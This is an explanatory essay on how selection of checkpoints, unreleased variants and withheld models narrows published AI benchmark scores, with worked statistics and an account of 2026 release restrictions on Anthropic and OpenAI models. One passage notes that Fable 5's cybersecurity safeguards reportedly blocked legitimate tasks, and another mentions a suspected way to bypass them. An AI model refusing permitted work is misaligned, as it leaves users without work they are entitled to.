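# How selection narrows the spread of scores in AI evaluations

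## Why the models we can measure are not a fair sample

An AI evaluation gives a model a set of tasks and scores its answers, for instance by the percentage of programming problems it solves. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and analysts collect them in tables and public leaderboards to judge how far apart the leading systems are and how quickly they improve. But before a model appears in these tables, its developer has usually tested it privately alongside many related models and used the results to decide which to keep. Developers tend to drop candidates that score badly. Recently they have also dropped some that scored too well on tests of skills that could be dangerous.

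The *candidate pool* is every model, variant or saved copy that existed before anyone dropped any. A *gate* is a rule that passes or stops a candidate based on a measured score, called the *gate score*. *Survivors* are the candidates that passed and that outsiders can therefore observe. *Spread* is how much scores differ from one another.

Published scores may lie close together because the systems are alike or because developers have removed the ones that differed. (Scores also bunch up when a test has become too easy to tell systems apart, which is called the *ceiling effect*.) The cause matters for forecasting. If training reliably produces similar systems, the next one will probably resemble the last few. If training produces widely varying systems and developers remove the outliers, the next system could score well outside the published range, and a company could be using it daily while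 nobody outside can test it.

### From a training run to a published score

One example is Claude Mythos 5.1, a language model that the AI company Anthropic introduced in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report of test results released with the model, describes how Anthropic pretrained it on a mix of internet text, other datasets and synthetic data from other models, then post-trained it to be an assistant. Anthropic took "snapshots" of the model at various points in this process and also had different versions, including a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. Outside testers tried different iterations, and their findings contributed to the decision to launch. The published scores come from the final snapshot unless the card notes otherwise.

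Candidates can drop out at three points on this route: during training, before launch and at release.

The first models developers discard are checkpoints, the snapshots saved during training. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) further trained open models of modest size on mathematics and commonsense questions, saving a checkpoint every 25 training steps. Their main set of 75 runs produced 1,038 checkpoints. A developer who keeps one per run, as is usual, discards 963 of them. In the median run, the best checkpoint scored 3.5 percentage points above the worst. These were short runs on small models, so this gap may not carry over to the largest systems. Keeping the best-scoring checkpoint involves a gate in the sense used here, but keeping the last one regardless of its score does not.

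Developers also train variants that they never release. Anthropic told the news site Axios that it trains and tests "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release". One of them, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), appeared to be more powerful than the company's top released model, and staff were using it heavily for coding and generating data. Outsiders usually don't know how many such variants exist, though *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) cites a documented case in which Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 and released the best.

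Finally, the models we can measure depend on decisions about release. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make a model called Claude Mythos Preview generally available, citing its large increase in capabilities, and offered it only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. In August, Axios reported, OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Governments can also restrict models. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that the US administration placed two Anthropic models under export controls in June. A delayed model is missing only temporarily, but a table compiled before its release will not include it.

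Selection removes models from both ends of the pool. Choosing among checkpoints and variants mostly removes weak candidates, while withholding models with dangerous skills removes strong ones, which can be very capable. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* says that an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the help of an unreleased version of Claude.

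### What a measured score is made of

Even for a candidate that survives, the published number is not quite the quantity an analyst wants. *True ability*, in the sense used throughout, is the score a candidate would average over unlimited test items of the same kind. A real test has a few hundred items, and a different few hundred would have given a somewhat different result. Classical test theory, which psychologists developed in the early twentieth century for testing people, writes this as

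measured score = true ability + noise,

where the noise averages zero and has no correlation with ability. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that nearly all current AI evaluations assume this model without mentioning it, simply by reporting an average over questions.

Here are five invented candidates. In practice nobody sees the two middle columns.

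| Candidate | True ability | Noise | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | +2 | 54 |
| B | 56 | −4 | 52 |
| C | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| D | 64 | +4 | 68 |
| E | 68 | −2 | 66 |

The measured scores average 60, and they lie 6, 8, 0, 8 and 6 points away from that average. The mean of the squares of those distances is 40, which is called the *variance*. Its square root, about 6.3, is the *standard deviation*. This is easier to interpret because it is in points, and it means that a typical candidate is roughly six points from the average. The same calculation gives a variance of 32 for true ability and 8 for the noise. These add up to 40 only because the noise here is uncorrelated with ability, as the theory requires.

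*Reliability* is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from true ability rather than noise. For these five it is 32/40, or 0.8. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) adopts a convention from psychological testing for AI models that grade other models' work, under which reliability above 0.7 is acceptable. This allows up to 30 per cent of the variance to be measurement error. Reliability also depends on which models take the test. It is lower for a group of near-identical models, because their true differences are smaller and the noise is the same.

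For a model that solves about 80 per cent of tasks, the noise in its score on a test of 500 independently drawn tasks has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so two models that score a point apart may well be ranked in the wrong order.

Jo and Wilson point out that an AI model's errors are partly systematic, which the simple equation does not account for. The model's score changes with the phrasing of the questions, the settings that control how randomly it picks words, and the instructions that precede the task. Adding more questions in the same format does not average these changes away. True ability therefore has to mean ability under one fixed set-up, and when two developers test under different set-ups, part of the gap between their scores comes from the difference in set-up.

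### Three effects that are easy to confuse

A gate at 60 removes every candidate with a lower measured score, so A and B disappear from the published record. C, D and E remain, with scores of 60, 68 and 66. The average rises from 60 to 64.7, and the standard deviation falls from 6.3 to 3.4. D has the top score even though its true ability is only 64, and E, the better model, comes second.

*Survivorship bias* is the mistake of judging a whole pool by the members that were selected, such as taking 64.7 as the typical result of this developer's training. *Range restriction* is the narrowing of spread, and the change in correlations, when only part of a population is observed. The *winner's curse* is that a score chosen because it was the highest tends to overstate true ability.

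These effects can occur separately. If the test had no noise, the gate would still raise the average and narrow the spread, but the top score would be correct, so there would be no winner's curse. If the developer published all five scores, nothing would be missing, but D's 68 would still be four points too high. This second situation is common on public leaderboards. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, examined SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks, when it listed 173 models. Two models shared first place with 79.2 per cent, which the researchers estimated was 0.9 points too high. Each model's score was an unbiased estimate on its own, but sorting the scores and taking the highest introduced bias.

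The direction of the gate also matters. Suppose scores of 60 to 68 were instead a worrying range on a test of hacking skill, and the developer held back every model that scored above 65. That would leave A, B and C, with measured scores of 54, 52 and 60. The standard deviation would still be 3.4, but the average would fall to 55.3. An analyst who looked only for suspiciously high averages would miss this kind of selection. Correcting for one effect also does not correct for the others. In the earlier example, taking four points of luck off D's score does not restore A or B to the sample.

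Range restriction also affects correlations, because selection changes how traits go together among those selected. University admissions are the textbook case, since staff see the later performance only of the students they admit. Small (2017), in *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests*, simulated applicants with two unrelated strengths, such as test scores and research experience, that both improved later performance. His simulated departments admitted roughly the top 23 per cent. Among admitted students, the correlation between a given strength and later performance could be far weaker than the positive link he had built into the simulation, and under some admission rules it could even be negative. This happens because a student admitted with a poor test score usually has another strength that makes up for it. If a developer releases only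 models that are good overall, a released model that is weak at mathematics may likewise tend to be strong at coding.

Selecting models on one trait also changes the distribution of other traits correlated with it, an effect called *incidental selection*. If coding and mathematics scores are positively correlated across the pool, a gate on coding alone will raise the average mathematics score of the models that pass and reduce the spread of those scores.

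### Why the scores are missing

Whether an analyst can correct for any of this depends largely on why the scores are missing. Statisticians use a classification that goes back to a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin and to the textbook he wrote with Roderick Little. *Bernoulli amputation* (2024) cites the textbook's 2020 edition for it. In the notation used here, Y is the complete table of scores, including the ones nobody can see, Y_obs is the visible part, and M is the pattern of gaps.

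- Data are *missing completely at random* if P(M | Y) = P(M): the chance of a given pattern of gaps does not depend on any score, seen or unseen.
- Data are *missing at random* if P(M | Y) = P(M | Y_obs): the chance may depend on visible scores, but once those are known the unseen ones make no further difference.
- Data are *missing not at random* if the chance depends on the missing values themselves, even after the observed data are taken into account.

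The term "missing at random" misleads people. Data that are missing at random may differ systematically from the data at hand, so long as other observed variables account for the whole difference (Bhaskaran and Smeeth, 2014, *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?*). The definition also varies. Rubin's original condition concerned only the pattern of gaps that actually arose, whereas most later writers require it of every pattern that could have arisen (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013, *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*). The formula above follows the later usage.

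If a server fault deleted test results regardless of model or task, the data would be missing completely at random. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, comes fairly close to this. It lacks 232 model outputs, 1.15 per cent of the total, but they all belong to three of its eighteen models and cluster in particular scenarios, so they are not randomly scattered. When the models were scored again using only the scenarios that all of them had completed, the top and bottom of the ranking stayed the same. Seven models in the middle changed places, each within its published margin. Judging by this second scoring, the gaps probably did little harm.

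Whether the discarded checkpoints' benchmark scores are missing at random depends on what data the analyst has as well as on what the developer did. A developer often scores every checkpoint on a small validation set, a batch of questions set aside for making choices, and runs the full benchmark only on the winner. If the developer chose using only the validation scores and still has them, they explain every gap, and the benchmark scores are missing at random. An outsider without the validation scores can tell only that the gaps are connected with how good the checkpoints were, so for the outsider the same scores are missing not at random.

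When a developer withholds a model because it scored too high on a dangerous skill, and keeps the score private, that score is a clear case of data missing not at random. Readers can't tell from the visible scores alone whether this has happened. Scores of 60, 66 and 68 could come from a complete pool of three models, or from the three left after two of the five in the table above were withheld.

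Standard statistical methods cope well with the two milder classes of missing data. Data missing not at random need an explicit model of how the gaps arose, built for each case, as *Two-stage maximum likelihood approach for item-level missing data in regression* notes. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tried this on public tables of benchmark results, which have gaps because researchers choose which datasets to report on. The technique models the score and the decision to report it together, and estimates the correlation between the unobserved influences on the two. In 8 of 13 attempts that correlation reached its limit of plus or minus one, a sign that the method had failed. The usable estimates included 0.87 for a pair of image-recognition benchmarks and −0.90 for machine translation, so even the direction of the bias was unstable. To work properly, the technique needs a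 variable that affects whether a score is reported but not the score itself. Conference page limits and dataset release dates are possible candidates.

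## Calculating how much a cut narrows the spread

A short formula gives the spread of scores among the candidates that pass a cutoff, given the cutoff and the distribution of scores in the whole candidate pool. Inferring the missing scores from the published ones is much harder. Outsiders seldom know the cutoff or the distribution exactly, but they can use the formula to calculate how much a plausible cutoff would narrow the spread, and so whether selection could explain why a set of published scores lies close together.

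### One cut through a bell curve

Suppose the scores in the pool follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Let z be a candidate's distance from the pool's mean, in standard deviations. The height of the curve at z is then φ(z) = e^(−z²/2)/√(2π). A gate at x stops every candidate below x and lets through a fraction p of the pool. Define

i = φ(x)/p,

the height of the curve at the cut divided by the fraction kept.

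The survivors' mean is the integral of zφ(z) from x upwards, divided by p. Because the slope of the bell curve at z is −zφ(z), that integral is simply φ(x), and the mean is i. The gate therefore raises the average by i standard deviations. Integration by parts gives the mean of z² among the survivors, which is 1 + xi. The variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean:

1 + xi − i² = 1 − k, where k = i(i − x).

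In these units the pool's variance is 1, so the gate multiplies the variance by 1 − k. *Limited Dependent Variables*, a chapter of Greene's econometrics textbook, gives the general result. If a normal pool has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the survivors have mean μ + iσ and variance σ²(1 − k). Greene adds that k is strictly between 0 and 1, so a cut always narrows a normal pool but never removes all of its spread.

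| Share of pool kept | Cut at x | Rise in mean (i) | Variance left (1 − k) | Standard deviation left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −1.28 | 0.20 | 71% | 84% |
| 75% | −0.67 | 0.42 | 53% | 73% |
| 50% | 0 | 0.80 | 36% | 60% |
| 25% | 0.67 | 1.27 | 24% | 49% |
| 10% | 1.28 | 1.75 | 17% | 41% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 2.67 | 10% | 31% |

Most of the narrowing comes from removing the lowest scorers. Dropping only the worst tenth of the pool removes 29 per cent of the variance, because variance depends on squared distances and the worst tenth lie far from the mean. Raising the cut from the top tenth to the top hundredth removes much less. This limits how much narrowing selection can explain. To shrink a normal pool's standard deviation to a tenth, the cut would have to be nearly ten standard deviations above the mean, where there would be no candidates.

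A gate that stops high scorers narrows the spread as much as one that stops the same share of low scorers, but it lowers the mean instead of raising it. Keeping the bottom half, for example, leaves 36 per cent of the variance and lowers the mean by 0.80 standard deviations.

Developers who both drop weak candidates and withhold dangerous ones cut the pool twice. With a lower cut at a and an upper cut at b, the same integration multiplies the variance by

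1 − [bφ(b) − aφ(a)]/p − ([φ(a) − φ(b)]/p)².

If the pool has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and only scores between 50 and 70 remain after the cut, the standard deviation falls to 5.4. The cut removes 32 per cent of the pool but leaves the mean at 60. Removing the lowest 32 per cent instead would have left a standard deviation of 6.9.

### When the gate score is noisy

We use the same pool, whose gate scores have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and a single gate at 60. The reliability is 0.8, so true ability contributes 80 of the measured variance of 100 and noise contributes 20. We assume that both are normally distributed and that the noise has the same variance for every candidate.

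The formula applies directly to the gate scores. The gate keeps the top half, so the survivors have a mean of 68.0 and a standard deviation of 6.0.

Calculating the spread of true ability takes one more step. In the full pool, a candidate with gate score s has an expected ability of 60 + 0.8(s − 60), because on average a fifth of any lead over the mean is luck. Actual abilities vary around this expectation with a variance of 16. Selection depends only on the score, so it doesn't change this variance and narrows only the part of ability that the score predicts. Among survivors, the variance of true ability is 0.8² × 36.3 + 16, or 39.3, which is a standard deviation of 6.3.

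| Quantity | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Pool: gate score | 60.0 | 10.0 |
| Pool: true ability | 60.0 | 8.9 |
| Survivors: gate score | 68.0 | 6.0 |
| Survivors: true ability | 66.4 | 6.3 |
| Survivors: score on a fresh retest | 66.4 | 7.7 |

In general the gate multiplies the variance of true ability by 1 − rk, where r is the reliability. Animal breeders have long used this formula to work out how much genetic variation will remain after they choose parents by an imperfect estimate of genetic merit. Van Grevenhof, Van Arendonk and Bijma (2012), in *Response to genomic selection*, apply it to cattle and other livestock, where breeders call the loss of variation the Bulmer effect. They write the multiplier in terms of accuracy, the correlation between estimated and true merit, whose square is the reliability. They also note that k does not depend on accuracy. For AI models,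 this means a poor test narrows the published gate scores just as much as a good one. With a reliability of 0.5, keeping the top half would leave 36 per cent of the variance in gate scores, but 68 per cent of the variance in true ability.

The survivors' gate scores are less spread out than their true abilities, even though each score is an ability plus some noise. In the full pool, the noise is unrelated to ability, so the two variances add and the scores are more spread out than the abilities. But a candidate with a true ability of 55 passes the gate only if luck adds at least five points, whereas one with an ability of 75 passes with almost any luck. The weaker survivors therefore tend to be the luckier ones, and their luck lifts their scores towards those of the stronger survivors. Among survivors, ability and noise have a correlation of about −0.39. Their variances sum to nearly 57,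 and the negative correlation reduces the total by about 20, leaving a variance of 36 in the gate scores.

This reversal occurs only when k exceeds 1/(1 + r). With a reliability of 0.8, the gate must remove more than about 37 per cent of the pool, so a lenient gate does not produce the reversal.

When the survivors take a fresh test, the new noise is unrelated to their ability, so the variances of ability and noise add again (39.3 + 20) and the standard deviation rises to 7.7. It stays below 10 because the survivors' abilities are closer together than those of the original group. The mean drops by 1.6 points, which is how much luck had raised the survivors' average score on the first test, and about one survivor in five would fall below the same cutoff. An independent evaluator who reran the benchmark on released models could therefore find lower and more widely spread scores than the developers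 reported, even if every developer had reported honestly and no model had changed.

### Effects on other benchmarks

The argument for true ability works for anything correlated with the gate score. Suppose a second benchmark has a correlation of ρ with it. The gate score then predicts a share ρ² of the variance on the second benchmark, and the gate shrinks that share to ρ²(1 − k). It does not touch the remaining 1 − ρ². Adding the two parts gives a multiplier of

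1 − ρ²k.

Suppose a developer keeps the top half of a pool by coding score, and mathematics scores correlate with coding scores at 0.70. If mathematics scores in the full pool had a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, those in the retained half have a mean of 55.6 and a standard deviation of 8.3. Selecting on coding alone has removed almost a third of the variance in mathematics scores.

The correlation between the two benchmarks also falls. The gate multiplies their covariance by 1 − k and their standard deviations by the square roots of 1 − k and 1 − ρ²k, so among survivors the correlation is

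ρ√(1 − k)/√(1 − ρ²k).

A correlation of 0.70 in the pool falls to 0.51 when the gate keeps the top half, and to 0.37 when it keeps the top tenth. Retesting is a special case where the second benchmark is the same test with new questions. In the worked example, two runs of the test correlate at 0.80 across the pool but only at 0.63 among the models that pass the gate. An analyst who estimated the test's reliability from released models alone would underestimate it.

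However, a gate on coding does not change the slope of the line that best predicts mathematics from coding, provided the relationship is a straight line with equal scatter along it. The gate removes candidates from one end of the line and leaves the rest where they were. Slopes are therefore safer than correlations for comparing survivors with a full pool, as long as the gate acted on the predictor.

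When the gate acts on the outcome, it also flattens the slope. Suppose we plot coding scores against the computing power used in training, with the same gate on coding at every level of computing power. Greene shows that the slope among the models that pass is the true slope multiplied by 1 − k, where k now depends on how far the gate is from the average score at that level of computing power. The visible slope is 36 per cent of the true slope where the average candidate scores exactly at the gate, and 89 per cent where the average is two standard deviations above it. The published trend therefore looks too shallow, mostly among the smaller training runs, because only unusually good small models passed the gate.

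### Gates on a total score

A developer may also judge candidates on several tests at once. Suppose the gate acts on the sum of a coding score and a mathematics score that are independent across the pool and have equal standard deviations. Let S be the sum of the two scores and D their difference. In a normal pool S and D are independent, so a gate on S multiplies the variance of S by 1 − k and leaves D alone. The covariance of coding and mathematics equals a quarter of the variance of S minus a quarter of the variance of D. In the full pool those variances are equal and the covariance is zero. After the gate S varies less than D, the covariance turns negative, and the correlation among survivors is

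−k/(2 − k).

Keeping the top half creates a correlation of −0.47 between two unrelated skills, and keeping the top tenth creates one of −0.71. This is called *Berkson's paradox*, after the statistician Joseph Berkson, who described it among hospital patients in the 1940s. The link between ability and noise in the worked example arises in the same way, because a gate score is their sum.

A gate that favours candidates good at two things can still create a negative association between them, as a small example from genetics shows. *Emerging issues in genomic selection* describes four equally common types of chromosome, which carry neither of two favourable genes, only the first, only the second, or both. Selection shrinks the share with neither by a fraction s and enlarges the share with both by the same fraction. Geneticists measure the association as the share with both times the share with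 neither, minus the product of the other two shares. It starts at zero and ends at −s²/16, because selection multiplies the first product by (1 − s)(1 + s), which is less than 1, and leaves the second unchanged.

Small's simulated university admissions offer a check on the formula. When admission depended on the sum of the two unrelated strengths, their correlation among admitted students was −0.62, the value the formula gives for the top 23 per cent. When the departments instead set an equal minimum for each strength and admitted the same share, the correlation stayed at about zero. So a cut can be strict without creating a trade-off between independent skills, as long as candidates have to pass on each one separately.

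Benchmark scores are often positively correlated in the pool, so a gate on their total has to remove that correlation before it can produce a negative one. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.70 in the pool, keeping the top half on their sum lowers the correlation to 0.35, compared with 0.51 when the gate acts on one of them alone. The same gate on the sum would reduce a pool correlation of 0.47 to zero and turn a weaker one negative. This change of sign also matters for distinguishing selection from real convergence.

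### Choosing the best of several

When a developer trains ten candidates and releases the best one, the winner only has to beat the second-best candidate, so there is no fixed threshold.

The highest of N independent scores lies below z only if all N do, which has probability Φ(z)^N, where Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve below z. Differentiating gives the maximum's density, NΦ(z)^(N−1)φ(z), and numerical integration gives its mean and standard deviation. For N = 10, the expected maximum is 1.54 standard deviations above the pool's mean. If many developers each pick the best of ten from separate pools of the same kind, the standard deviation of their winners' scores is 0.59 times that of a pool. With two candidates per developer, the mean and standard deviation are 0.56 and 0.83. With a hundred, they are 2.51 and 0.43, so even then the winner's score depends partly on chance.

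In the worked example, the best of ten would average 75.4 with a standard deviation of 5.9. The reasoning about noise also applies here, because the developer again chooses on the score alone. The winners' true abilities average 72.3 with a standard deviation of 6.2, so a typical winner's published score is about three points too high.

Releasing the best of each group of ten candidates narrows the spread of scores less than keeping the top tenth of one large pool, although both methods discard nine candidates in ten. The top tenth of the example pool has a standard deviation of only 4.1. Choosing the best of ten leaves a wider spread because it keeps one candidate from every group, even when all ten happen to be mediocre, and discards good runners-up from strong groups.

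Real pools also have different averages, since one developer may have better data or more computing power. Choosing the best of ten does not reduce these differences. If the averages had a standard deviation of five points, the winners' standard deviation would be 7.7 instead of 5.9.

### When a gate leaves the spread unchanged or widens it

Discarding scores can leave the remaining ones more spread out. Lin's *Why does the variance shrink when you truncate a normal distribution?* gives an example with three possible values. The same could happen at a release gate. Suppose that 98 models score 70 on a test of a dangerous skill, one scores 69 and one scores 30. The standard deviation is 4.0. If the developer withholds every model scoring 70 or more, the two remaining scores, 69 and 30, have a standard deviation of 19.5.

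A normal pool can't behave like this because its density is *log-concave*, meaning that the logarithm of the density never curves upwards. For the bell curve, the logarithm is −z²/2 plus a constant, which curves downwards everywhere. Chen (2011) shows in *A Partial Order on Uncertainty and Information* that for any pool with a log-concave density, narrowing the interval from which scores can come never increases their variance. Zou (2025) proves in *Log-concave functions and transformations thereof* that truncating such a pool keeps the density log-concave, so a second or third gate on the same score cannot widen the spread either.

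Mixing two log-concave pools can produce one that is not log-concave, and this seems a likely way for the property to fail in practice. Suppose a developer has 90 small models that all score within a point or so of 40 and 10 large ones that score about 80. A cut that drops the 80 weakest small models leaves ten of each size and raises the standard deviation from about 12 to about 20.

The exponential distribution is the borderline case. If the number of candidates above a given score halves with every further five points, scores above a high threshold are spread out in exactly the same way as scores above a low one. Raising the threshold shifts the selected group's scores up without changing their variance. *Variance Residual Life Ageing Intensity Function* (Singh, 2024) shows that the exponential is the only distribution for which this holds at every threshold.

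Raising the gate widens the spread when the tails are heavier. In one of Singh's examples, a fraction 1/(t + 1)³ of the pool scores above t, and the variance of those scores is 3(t + 1)²/4. Moving the gate from 0 to 1 therefore keeps an eighth of the pool and quadruples the variance. The shape of the pool can matter more than how strict the gate is. Keeping the top tenth leaves 1 per cent of the variance if scores are spread evenly over a range, 17 per cent if they are normal, 100 per cent if they are exponential and 464 per cent in Singh's example.

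Singh takes the general rule from earlier work on the lifetimes of machine parts. A survivor's lead is its distance above the gate. Raising the gate slightly reduces the variance if the standard deviation of the leads is smaller than their mean, and increases it if the standard deviation is larger. *Methods to distinguish between polynomial and exponential tails* (2011) uses the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean to distinguish types of tail. In the worked example, the leads have a mean of 8.0 and a standard deviation of 6.0, a ratio of about 0.76. The ratio is 1 for the exponential and 1.73 in Singh's example. An analyst who knows where the gate was can compute the ratio from published scores, but it describes only the part of the pool above the gate.

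Percentage scores cannot exceed 100, which limits their spread after a cut. The standard deviation of scores confined between two limits is at most half the distance between them, so scores that pass a gate at 90 per cent have a standard deviation of at most 5 points, whatever the distribution of scores in the original pool. Measures without an upper limit, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, have no such bound.

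Even when every pool is normal, published scores can be widely spread because developers set different gates. Suppose two developers draw on identical pools, with the usual mean of 60 and standard deviation of 10, and publish the same number of models. One sets its gate at 50 and the other at 70. Their published scores have standard deviations of 7.9 and 4.5, but their means are 62.9 and 75.3. Because the means are so far apart, the combined scores have a standard deviation of 8.9, close to the pool's 10. If instead one developer published every candidate and the other published only those above 80, about one in 44, the combined standard deviation would be 14.

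## Release gates and the outcomes they hide

Suppose a developer trains ten models whose scores come from the normal pool used earlier, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. Withholding either the worst or the best model shrinks the expected gap between the highest and lowest published scores from 31 points to 25. But withholding the best also lowers the expected top published score from about 75 to 70. Analysts who follow the leading systems look mainly at the top score, so withholding one strong model can mislead them more than withholding several weak ones.

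### Lower and upper gates

A lower gate stops candidates that perform too badly. *TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical imaging model that a developer updates with data from a second hospital's new scanners. The update must not make the model worse for patients at the first hospital. *TRACE* ranks updates by the risk of such damage, using a score that combines how far the new model's outputs differ from the old one's with how far the new data differ from the original data. The score worked well on image-recognition benchmarks, though these are far simpler than the release of a large language model.

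Safety pass marks are usually lower gates too, because they remove the worst-behaved models in the pool. This is true even when the test counts harmful answers and the developer stops the models with the highest counts.

An upper gate stops a candidate because it is too good at something dangerous, such as breaking into computer systems. It probably also removes some of the highest programming scores, through incidental selection. If hacking and programming scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.70, and a developer withholds the top tenth of candidates by hacking score, the average programming score falls by 0.14 standard deviations and the variance by 14 per cent.

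Many upper gates only delay a release. When the model comes out, the range of public scores suddenly widens. An analyst who dates progress by release will see a pause and then a jump, even if the developer's models improved steadily.

### The US restrictions of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 the White House issued an executive order that set up a voluntary 30-day review of very capable models before release. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing, as *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights) points out.

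A week later Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. Anthropic had limited Mythos 5 to partners, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), so it had already put an upper gate on one of the two models. On 12 June, three days after the launch according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had to disable the models for all customers to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

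According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, the Department of Commerce imposed these export controls and lifted them on 30 June. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that the government gave some "trusted" US organisations access to Mythos 5 a few days earlier, and that Anthropic planned to start restoring general access on 1 July.

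OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in late June under a different arrangement. At the government's request, it first offered the model only to a small group of partners, which *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts at around 20 organisations. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI calls this restriction voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. OpenAI still objected to making it the long-term default, saying it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems against attack.

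In the last days of June, most outsiders could not test either company's newest models. Any scores the developers had already published stayed in the tables. But independent evaluators had been able to test Fable 5 for only three days, unless Anthropic had invited them to test it before its launch.

Some gates can lower a model's score without removing the model from the table. Even when Fable 5 was available, its public scores may have understated what the underlying model could do. Anthropic had added strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity, and wrote that many users found them too broad. If the safeguards also blocked legitimate tasks, Fable 5 would score lower on a test of hacking skill than the same model without them.

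The formula for the variance left after a cut requires a score and a cutoff, and outsiders have neither for the June order. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed the concern was about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and that the demonstration it had reviewed found only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. If that is right, the order did not separate more capable models from less capable ones. Anthropic is not a neutral source, but Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, also called the letter "standardless".

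The thresholds for future reviews may also stay unknown. The law firm Paul, Weiss expected that the benchmarks for deciding which models the executive order covers would be classified and so might never become public. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly completed its framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still listed which models the framework covers among the questions that nobody outside could answer. An analyst who finds no new model from a developer therefore can't tell whether the developer has one under review or has none at all.

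### Why rejected candidates matter for checking a test

A release test is useful only if it predicts what a model will do once people use it. Checking this requires comparing test results with the model's behavior after release, but candidates that the gate stopped were never released, so they have no such behavior to compare.

Suppose a developer tests 100 candidates, releases 80 and later finds that four of the 80 did serious harm. The 20 it stopped might all have been harmless or all harmful, so the test may have caught anywhere from none of the harmful candidates to 20 of 24 (83 per cent). More data about the 80 will not narrow that range.

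Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this the *selective labels problem* in a 2017 paper. A "label" here is an outcome, which the developer sees only for the candidates it selected. In bail decisions, for example, a defendant can fail to return to court only if the judge releases them. Released defendants may differ from jailed defendants with the same criminal record, so their behavior may not show what the jailed defendants would have done. The judge also noticed things that are not in the record, such as how each defendant behaved in the courtroom, and may have released the more reliable ones.

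Officials who block a model's release over an undisclosed security concern are in a similar position to the judge. Two models with identical public scores may differ on that very concern, so what the released model does is a poor guide to what the blocked one would have done.

### When the gate acts on a recorded score

The problem changes if the gate acts only on a score that the developer keeps. Schultzberg (2026) works this out in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* for companies that change a product built on a language model, for instance by rewriting its instructions or replacing the underlying model. These changes are much smaller and more frequent than the launch of a new leading model.

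A company can find out whether such a change helps by running an A/B test, which gives the new version to a random group of users and compares them with users who still have the old one. That takes time, so the company would rather rely on an evaluation it can run before release. Under Schultzberg's rule, the company ships a change if its measured gain on the evaluation is large enough, drops it if the measured loss is large enough, and runs an A/B test on anything in between.

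To set the thresholds, let g be the gain on the evaluation. A log of past changes, with both their evaluation gains and their A/B results, shows how the two go together. If both are normally distributed, the expected benefit to users, m(g), is a straight line in g, and actual benefits scatter around it with a standard deviation s that is the same everywhere. The probability that a change does users no good, or harms them, is

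Φ(−m(g)/s).

A company that accepts a 10 per cent risk of this therefore ships whenever m(g) is at least 1.28s.

Schultzberg's running example is a customer-support agent, where the benefit of a change is the rise in the share of requests the agent resolves. In percentage points, his numbers give m(g) = 0.05 + 0.093(g − 0.5) and s = 0.216. The company ships changes that gain at least 2.94 points on the evaluation and kills those that lose at least 3.02. It therefore ships 14 per cent of changes and kills 6 per cent on the evaluation alone, and runs A/B tests on the other 80 per cent.

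Estimating the line takes some care, because both the evaluation gains and the A/B results are noisy. In the example, evaluation gains really account for 60 per cent of the variance in benefits, but the raw log would suggest 24 per cent. Schultzberg subtracts the known noise to recover the true relationship. (A log that an earlier gate has already filtered needs a further correction.)

In his one trial on real data, no changes passed the rule. The trial used 183 headline changes from the Upworthy Research Archive, a collection of experiments in which a website showed readers different headlines for the same article. An AI judge rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how many people clicked. The ratings explained only 2.3 per cent of the variance in the effect on clicks, even after the correction for noise. The fitted rule would have required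 a gain of 134 points on a scale where the largest possible gain is 100. Rejecting every change is sensible when clarity does not predict clicks, but it means the trial can't show how often the rule would be wrong about changes that passed.

### What the gate stops its owner from noticing

Once the company adopts the rule, it no longer learns how changes shipped without an A/B test affect users. It can still estimate the line from the changes it does test. The gate selected only on g, which the company has recorded, so the missing outcomes are missing at random. Under the normal model, the company can extend the line to gains larger than those it tested.

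The company can't check that the line continues above the shipping threshold, however. Schultzberg proves this with a counterexample. He leaves everything below the threshold unchanged, and above it he sets each change's true benefit to a loss of one unit with probability r and a gain of one unit otherwise. The company's data look exactly the same whether r is 0 or 1, so no statistical test on those data can distinguish a gate that ships only improvements from one that ships only harmful changes.

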